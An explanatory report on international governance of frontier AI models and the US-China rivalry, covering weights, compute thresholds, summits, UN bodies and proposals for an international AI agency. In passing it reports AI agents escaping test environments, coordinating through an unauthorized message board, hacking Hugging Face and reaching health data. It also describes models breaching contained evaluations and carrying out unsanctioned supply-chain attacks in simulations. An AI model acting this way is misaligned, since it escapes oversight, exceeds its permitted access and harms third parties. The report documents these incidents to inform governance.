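# International AI governance and the US-China contest over frontier models

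## What is a frontier model, and why might countries want joint rules for it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can lose the label within months as more capable ones appear. In late 2026, most frontier models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and from Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others in China.

International governance of frontier models means agreement among governments on how developers may build, test, release or use them. Proposals range from shared testing standards to a treaty limiting how much computing power anyone may use for training. The US and China have both taken part in such discussions while treating their best models as sources of national power. These positions are hard to reconcile because, under joint rules, governments would have to show each other things they would rather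 keep secret.

### Weights, access and distillation

A frontier model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the network text and other data in short pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word) and adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the next token better. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, write code or work through a long task. The final values of the parameters, called weights, are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

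Most American developers sell access through an API, so customers send requests over the internet and the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can log a request, refuse it, block the customer or withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights gives up these controls, because anyone can download and privately run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also retrain it, which can include removing the refusals that the developer built in. The same model can be offered both ways. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot began selling access to its latest model on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4.

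Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, others can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can, for instance, send the stronger model many questions and use its answers as training data. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model is more contentious, and The Decoder reported that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic.

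### Training compute

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. It appeals to people who write rules because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Only active parameters count because many recent models send each token through only part of the network. Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

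The formula can also estimate the amount of training data from the compute used. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training one of Alibaba's 2025 models, which has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That implies about 36 trillion training tokens.

Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. The formula covers the main training run and can miss much of the later reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Methods also improve, so a newer model can match an older one with less compute. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scored 150 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scored 148, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much training compute, though it marks the GPT-5 figure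 as speculative. If the estimate is even roughly right, a legal threshold fixed in FLOP will miss a growing number of capable models.

### Models as strategic assets

A strategic asset is something a state sees as a source of national power, and so guards, denies to rivals and wants to use first. A frontier model can qualify if it does valuable military, intelligence or economic work that rivals cannot yet match. The state may then want first use, which gives its own agencies a head start; denial, which keeps rivals away from the model; or control over release, which is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a developer offers the model, including at home.

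Policies aimed at one of these can affect another. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes two American measures from June 2026. An executive order provided for first use through a voluntary preview, in which the government sees certain models before any other partner. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed denial by ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid the difficulties of complying, so the order also stopped a release within the United States. China's developers have gone further in the opposite direction, giving up denial by publishing model weights to seek wide adoption abroad.

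The best public evidence for why governments see software this way came on December 1, 2026, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must break into without human help. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. In its earlier ranges AISI had planted a weak route for models to find, and here it planted none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and gives the results for the three OpenAI models tested:

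| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The best result in April was much weaker. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI range, a 32-step attack on a small, poorly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

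Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the December test. The network was smaller than most corporate networks, and no security staff were watching it or responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. This put them roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold, although they had no login credentials. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the public can do with the released version.

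That last limit matters less for a government, because a state agency with privileged access, or a spy service that stole the weights, could also run the model without safeguards. AISI said its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. If a model can do this for a few hundred dollars, a government has reason to get it first and keep it from adversaries.

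### Who leads, and by how much

American closed models lead, and by most measures the best Chinese open-weight models are three to eight months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score an earlier Anthropic model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

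Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Estimates also depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. This is probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, in which case the shorter estimates understate the lag.

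On hacking specifically, Chinese models looked weaker in the summer. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. According to The Decoder, AISI had earlier estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

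None of these figures compares the two countries exactly. Some Chinese developers keep their best weights private, and labs in either country may have stronger unreleased models. For safety, the open-weight lag may be more important, since it gives a rough idea of how long a dangerous ability stays available only through an API. If the past pattern holds, downloadable models could match the Zero Energy result some time in 2027. But they may take longer, as AISI warned earlier this year that past lags do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

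### Risks that cross borders

Misuse is the most immediate of these risks. An attacker can use a model running in one country to attack a hospital or bank in another. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that as of September 2026 cyberattacks had not yet risen to match the new capabilities. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency blamed hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers," and added that the attackers were exploiting old, familiar weaknesses. So far AI has made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, a smaller change than the Zero Energy result suggests is possible.

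Biological weapons are the other standard worry about misuse. A model that could guide someone without specialist training in making a dangerous pathogen would threaten every country an outbreak could reach. For this reason, AISI tests models' abilities in chemistry and biology alongside its cyber work.

Frontier models can cause accidents without an attacker. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations that their testers had meant to contain. In most cases the models got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Because the internet crosses borders, a test that goes wrong in one country can affect systems in another.

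Loss of human control would be a more serious version of the same thing, in which a capable system pursues a course of action that its operators did not want and cannot stop. Nothing on that scale has happened. But AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations don't establish how often such behavior would occur, or succeed, outside test conditions.

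Haste makes all of these problems worse, because a developer or government that fears losing a race has a reason to shorten testing. President Trump has said that the nation leading in AI "wins" and that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

National rules can reduce these risks but cannot contain them, because a country that licenses its own developers and punishes its own hackers still has no authority over laboratories abroad. It also cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, which is why AISI called the growing cyber abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." Strict rules in one country may also move customers, or the lead in AI, to another. Rival governments share some of the concern. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in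 June that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months, and Martin notes a similar warning from the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official.

### The danger of too much control

Some governments and developers think the greater danger is that a few companies or states will control the best models. Beijing has accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese firms to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", and The Wire China quotes Xi Jinping urging a July 2026 conference to "encourage open-source." Beijing has an obvious interest in making this complaint, but critics outside China share the concern. RUSI objects that the June executive order lets the US government decide access using classified criteria, and that the cut-off of foreigners showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a 2024 letter that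 open release keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. By April 2026 Meta was offering its Muse Spark model through an API.

Some people fear the opposite just as strongly. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calling a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape."

Part of this dispute is over a factual question: whether wide access helps defenders as much as attackers. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September that it does not at present, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. If he is right, openly releasing the strongest hacking models has a serious downside. But countries that agree to keep weights closed would still have to settle who would restrain a government holding the only copies.

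### Kinds of agreement

A bilateral arrangement has two parties, and a multilateral one has three or more. Because the United States and China build most frontier models, a deal between them could cover much of the field quickly. But it would leave out nearly all the countries that a failure could harm, and it would not bind a developer that moved to one of them.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. It usually also needs domestic approval; in the United States, two thirds of the senators present must consent to a formal treaty. A declaration states what governments intend or believe, and a government that ignores one mainly damages its reputation. Either form can have two parties or many. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles was bilateral, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is multilateral.

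Countries may break a treaty even though it is legally binding, because no world police force enforces it. A modest agreement that both sides want to keep can achieve more than a strict one that neither side can verify. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before Trump and Xi's planned September 2026 meeting that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" and was not necessary. She said it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

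## What have international forums agreed so far?

Governments have signed many texts about AI since 2019, but hardly any of them create obligations. The exception is a Council of Europe convention, which binds countries that ratify it but has no rules specific to frontier models. The texts that directly address frontier models are voluntary, and the US and Chinese governments have both accepted only the most general of them.

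### Early principles and a code for developers

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. Its members and several other countries agreed to promote AI that respects human rights, works safely and has someone accountable for its results. China is not a member, but it endorsed nearly the same principles through the G20 a month later. In 2024 the OECD countries revised the principles to account for general-purpose models, adding that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The principles are not legally binding, and they cover every kind of AI, so they set no test specific to frontier models.

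In October 2023, the G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems. The code was the main product of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started that May. Under the code, developers should test models before and after release, publish their limitations, share information about incidents and protect model weights from theft. Since 2025, the OECD has published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code, but it does not audit them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the first round. China is not a G7 member and had no part in writing the code.

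### The AI summits

Britain invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on frontier AI along with the European Union. They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern. They also backed an international scientific report on the risks, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went on to lead. The declaration imposed no limits, but it was close to the shared acknowledgment of risk that Sacks was hoping to get from Washington and Beijing in 2026.

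At the Seoul summit of May 2024, companies made more specific promises. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks that name the severe risks their models could pose and set a threshold at which each risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company writes its own thresholds, judges for itself whether it has crossed them, and can revise them later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign the commitments at Seoul. The Chinese government took part in the ministers' meeting there but did not sign the ministers' statement.

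Seoul also led to a network of national AI safety institutes such as Britain's AISI. Nine countries, including the US, Britain, Japan and Kenya, launched it with the European Union in San Francisco that November. China was not among them. The institutes test the same models in parallel to learn why their results differ. Any later agreement would need this work, since countries cannot enforce a common limit if their laboratories measure it differently. The network cannot make a developer hand over a model. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

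In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a summit statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that had little to do with catastrophic risk. The US and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text did too little on national security and gave no practical clarity on global governance. Yvette Cooper later called for global AI rules as British foreign secretary. She also expected less from Washington as a global referee, according to The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*.

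The New Delhi summit of February 2026 regained American and British support. Nearly ninety countries and organizations, including China, endorsed its declaration, which deals mostly with spreading the benefits of AI through skills, shared tools and wider access to computing power. Everything in it is voluntary. Kratsios, the US science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the declaration, which suggests that doing so committed countries to very little.

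### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The US, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use, and to give people a way to complain when the systems do not. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. China took no part in the convention, and although the US signed under President Biden, ratification under Trump looks very unlikely.

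The convention would do little about the risks in the previous section, even for a country that ratifies it. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defense. It also exempts most research on systems that are not yet in use, so it would usually not cover a dangerous model in a laboratory. Each government can choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures."

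### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly passed its first two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The US led the one in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for development. China led the one in July, on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's text. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, delivered at the Security Council that December, Kariuki thanked the US on Britain's behalf for leading the March resolution. Both resolutions are recommendations, and neither covers military AI. They are evidence that the two powers could cooperate when the subject was development and neither had to give anything up.

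In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence and reports every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss policy. Secretary-General António Guterres said the two would "provide every country a seat at the table" (UN News, 2025). Neither body has regulatory power. The Panel may not prescribe policy, the Dialogue ends in a summary by its co-chairs, and both must keep to non-military AI. Even so, the US and Paraguay voted against the Panel's members when the Assembly approved them 117 to 2 in February 2026.

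The Panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, has worked quickly for an intergovernmental body. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, 40 experts from 37 countries wrote the Panel's preliminary report, serving as individuals rather than for their governments. A central finding was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI capabilities. In September the Panel followed with a brief on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The brief covered an incident from two months earlier. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, recounts that in July OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The Panel cannot compel a company to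 give it records, so its evidence depends on what developers and their victims disclose.

The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in 2026. In a speech in the city that July, Guterres called for globally harmonized rules and warned about AI power concentrating in a few countries and companies, according to Pakistan Today's *UN chief calls for global AI rules* (2026).

| Instrument | United States | China | Legal force | Reach over frontier models |
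| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | Yes | Through the G20 version | None | General principles only |
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Yes | No | None | Direct; companies volunteer |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes | Yes | None | Names the risks, sets no rules |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Most leading developers | Zhipu AI and a few others | None | Direct; companies set the limits |
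| General Assembly resolutions (2024) | Yes | Yes | None | General principles only |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signed | No | Binds countries that ratify | Indirect, with wide exemptions |
| Paris statement (2025) | No | Yes | None | Slight |
| UN Panel and Dialogue (2025) | Opposed the Panel's membership | Yes | None | Study and discussion |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Yes | Yes | None | Slight |

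### September 2026 in New York

On September 12, 2026, before leaders gathered for that month's General Assembly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk also said that development needed to slow, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not join them, according to The Indian Awaaz's *UN chief António Guterres urges global cooperation on AI safety* (2026). Referring to Amodei's proposal, Guterres warned reporters against a race to the bottom on safety. In the Assembly's debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, whereas five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

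In his speech to the Assembly, Trump rejected international governance of AI as a "globalist scheme." He has also dismissed worries about AI risk as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy," according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). In the same month as the speech, though, his government agreed with China to set up an incident channel. He seems to object to international bodies with authority over American companies, but not to deals that Washington makes itself.

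The Security Council met on September 23. It has fifteen members and can impose obligations on every country in the UN, but any of the five permanent members, which include the US and China, can veto a resolution. The Council had discussed AI several times since its first meeting on the subject in July 2023, where China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse," as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported. But it had never acted on AI as a body. The closest it had come was on December 31, 2025, when four members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, made a joint statement, according to Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

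France, which held the presidency, convened the September session as a briefing, so members had no resolution to vote on. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within more people's reach. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents also supported holding the meeting. Hugging Face's investigators had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the day of the session, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into official health data, as the Center on International Cooperation notes.

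Bengio spoke first. He said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks, "yet offer no convincing technical solutions." He acknowledged that many people see such warnings as marketing, but said independent experts had validated the agents' behavior. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He wanted governments to license frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements promoting systems that are safe by design.

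Altman told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it (make it pursue the goals its developers intend), monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common international standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. He also wanted fast incident reports and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other of new vulnerabilities.

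Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which was hit by the July attack, drew a different lesson from it. He argued that the greatest danger is an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He therefore opposed keeping increasingly capable systems entirely closed, and suggested requiring companies to share the complete record of what their agents did in an incident. He also criticized fear-based and science-fiction talk about AI, which set him somewhat apart from the other three.

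### Amodei's three steps

Amodei, speaking by video, came closest to proposing a program. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*, reports that he wanted the Council to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Evaluation and verification systems would come next, so that states could assess frontier models and check that others were keeping their commitments. The last part was global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of AI incidents that threaten global security.

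The first step looks easy because much of it already exists. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means, including with AI. A new ban would add something only if it gave governments or developers specific duties, such as ensuring that models refuse to help. The convention also shows why the second step is harder. It has no inspectors, and negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001 when the US rejected the draft. Progress may still be possible, since Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

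Countries may be able to set up the notification system before the other measures. All four speakers asked for better disclosure of incidents, although they disagreed about much else, and a government can report an incident without admitting foreign inspectors to its laboratories. The system would first need Bengio's common definition of an incident, because without one each country could decide not to count events that embarrassed it.

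The United States and China, the governments that matter most, gave little sign of taking up the program as a whole. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Swartz's *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (2026) notes that the session put the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic at odds with their own country's president.

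### Would safety rules favor the leaders?

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, supported human control of AI and guardrails against an arms race. But he warned that a safety agenda could become a strategy of "technological exclusion" if a few countries set the pace of frontier AI while restrictions hold everyone else back. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) has the fullest account of the speech. Dar wanted decisions made under the UN with every country taking part, and he pointed to Pakistan's founding membership of WAICO, the cooperation organization that China initiated. At the same session, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said developing countries should not simply receive standards that they had little part in writing.

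Their fear is plausible. Licensing and testing cost money, and OpenAI can afford them more easily than a new company in Lahore can. An agreed slowdown would also tend to preserve the current leaders' advantage, and two of those leaders asked for common rules at the meeting, in person or by video.

Altman replied that leaving things alone does not spread power either. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments answerable to their people must shape them (BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). His rivals at Anthropic had been saying this for some time. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, Clark (2023) told the Council's first AI meeting that governments could not leave the technology solely to private companies. Bengio, who does not sell a frontier model, lists the concentration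 of power as a threat that countries should tackle together, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants no rules at all, but Dar was not asking for that. The strength of his objection depends on the type of rule. A duty to test only the most capable models would first affect the American and Chinese companies that build them, and would not affect a Pakistani developer for years. His objection is stronger against rules about who may use a model. Washington's order in June cutting off all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models plainly excluded Pakistanis, and Pakistan had no say in it.

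### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On November 23, 2026, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres urged UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested they could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other's.

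Guterres took the proposal to the Security Council the next day. He spoke of "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted companies to be held accountable, and compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. All of this overlaps heavily with what Altman and Amodei had requested in September, but it adds independent oversight, the part Washington has most firmly refused.

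The countries that build the fewest frontier models responded most warmly. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that the summit's participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. They also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). At the Security Council, Pakistan repeated its call for guardrails and said that decisions on nuclear weapons must stay under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

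Industry was split, as it had been in September. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that some executives want a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. It also reported that the agreement Trump secured from company leaders in September relied mainly on self-regulation.

A year would be quick by recent standards. After its members endorsed the idea of a scientific panel in September 2024, the UN took eleven months to pass a resolution creating it and another six to appoint the panel's members, even though the panel has no power over anyone. The Council of Europe needed more than two years to negotiate its convention among mostly friendly governments. The Global Dialogue next meets in New York in 2027, before the deadline, and is an obvious place to work on a text. Guterres will not lead that work because his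 term ends on December 31, 2026.

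## What would an international AI agency do?

Guterres's framework would need an organization to run it. An international AI agency is a proposed body that states would create to set standards for advanced AI, inspect it, or develop it jointly. The idea became prominent in spring 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than people. Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

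*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight functions an international AI agency could perform. Four concern science and technology: safety research, consensus on risks, building frontier models and spreading access to them. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new institutions, included emergency response as a separate function. Ho and colleagues divided their eight functions among four institutions, and the Carnegie Endowment also expected several overlapping bodies instead of one agency.

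Most proposals are modeled on an existing organization, usually the climate panel (IPCC), the civil aviation body (ICAO), the IAEA or the physics laboratory CERN.

### A scientific panel like the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has scientists review published research instead of conducting its own. Governments approve the summary line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later. The UN's scientific panel on AI follows the same basic model, including the rule that it may inform policy but not prescribe it.

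Ho and colleagues note that a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. The evidence is much harder to get for AI, because anyone can measure the atmosphere but much of what matters about frontier models is in company records. Maas and Villalobos cite another objection, that the IPCC followed nearly two decades of international climate assessments. AI had no such groundwork. A full IPCC assessment also takes five to seven years, longer than ChatGPT has existed.

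Short reports avoid some of this. The UN panel published its brief on AI agents on September 21, 2026, two days before the Security Council met. In Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), Bengio explains that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had occurred together in a real system that summer. Governments could hardly have approved the brief line by line in the time available, so the panel probably gained speed but lost some political weight.

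### Standards and audits like ICAO's

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member countries. It sets minimum safety standards and audits each government's oversight of aviation, while national regulators oversee the airlines. It cannot punish anyone, but its members can enforce its standards. When American regulators decided in 2021 that Mexico's oversight fell short of ICAO standards, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. China recognizes foreign flight crew licenses only if they meet ICAO standards.

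Civil aviation's safety record under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is encouraging. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when ICAO was founded, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the improvement.

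But officials can turn away a plane where it needs to land, while a model can arrive as a download. Aviation regulators can also count crashes to judge whether their rules work, whereas AI regulators have only a short and patchy record of incidents. The biggest difference is probably in what governments want. The US and China both benefit when the other's planes land safely, and they can discuss how to achieve that without revealing much. With frontier models, explaining why a safety standard is needed might reveal how to build a better model.

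### Certifying states, step by step

Trager and colleagues propose an aviation-style system run by an International AI Organization (IAIO). It covers civilian AI only, because they expect military arms control to take longer. It would work like this:

1. The IAIO sets minimum standards together with national regulators, companies and outside experts.
2. Each state passes laws requiring licenses for large training runs, for the companies that carry them out, and for data centers with more than about 1,000 specialized chips. A data center may not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.
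3. The IAIO audits the state, checking that the laws exist and that its regulator can enforce them.
4. If the state passes, the IAIO certifies it. National regulators go on dealing with the companies.
5. Certified states refuse to import AI products whose supply chains include uncertified states. They can also refuse to export chips and models to those states.

The report suggests 10^24 FLOP as an example threshold for a large training run. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's 2025 model used nearly five times as much. The threshold was always meant to change, but this shows how quickly it can go out of date.

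Trager and colleagues also offer a stricter version, in which a state must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Under most treaties, some member has to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would prefer that another did it. Under this version, the penalty would apply automatically, and members would have to act to lift it.

Joining the system would be an easy choice for a small country with, say, a few software exporters and one large data center. It would have to license the data center, but if it stayed out, it would lose customers and chips. If it cannot afford a specialist regulator, the IAIO can monitor its companies on request.

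### What if a large state refuses to join?

Suppose the United States and Europe join but China does not. The members stop selling China advanced chips, but Washington already restricts those sales, so this adds little pressure. The import ban could hurt China more, but it is hard to apply to open-weight models. Read strictly, it could cover a toaster that a Chinese engineer designed with Alibaba's model. Members would have to narrow the ban, and countries that depend on Chinese technology might stay out altogether. The likely result is two trading blocs, one of which has common safety rules.

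An American refusal would be worse for the system. The members would have to give up OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, and they could hardly threaten to withhold chips from the country whose companies design most of them, so they would probably make an exception. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a key state could start a cascade that makes compulsory enforcement optional, if the agreement survives at all. Each market that reopens to uncertified products reduces what other countries lose by staying out.

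ICAO survived a refusal of this kind when the Soviet Union stayed away from its founding conference in 1944 and joined only in 1970. But Western countries could do without Soviet airlines far more easily than the rest of the world could now do without American AI. Certification therefore puts the most pressure on countries that don't build frontier models and the least on the US and China, which build most of them.

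### Inspections like the IAEA's

The IAEA sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. A state declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements. They use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They know about how much material a bomb requires, which for plutonium is roughly 8 kilograms.

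An AI agency could do something similar with chips, but not with weights.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a thief copy it? | No | No | Yes, perfectly |
| What can inspectors count? | Kilograms | Chips and their power use | Known copies only |
| What does a theft leave behind? | A shortfall | Missing chips | Possibly nothing, since the original stays in place |
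| Can the owner get it back? | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not once copies have spread |

A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running it takes far less computing power than training it, so a thief would not need a giant data center to use it.

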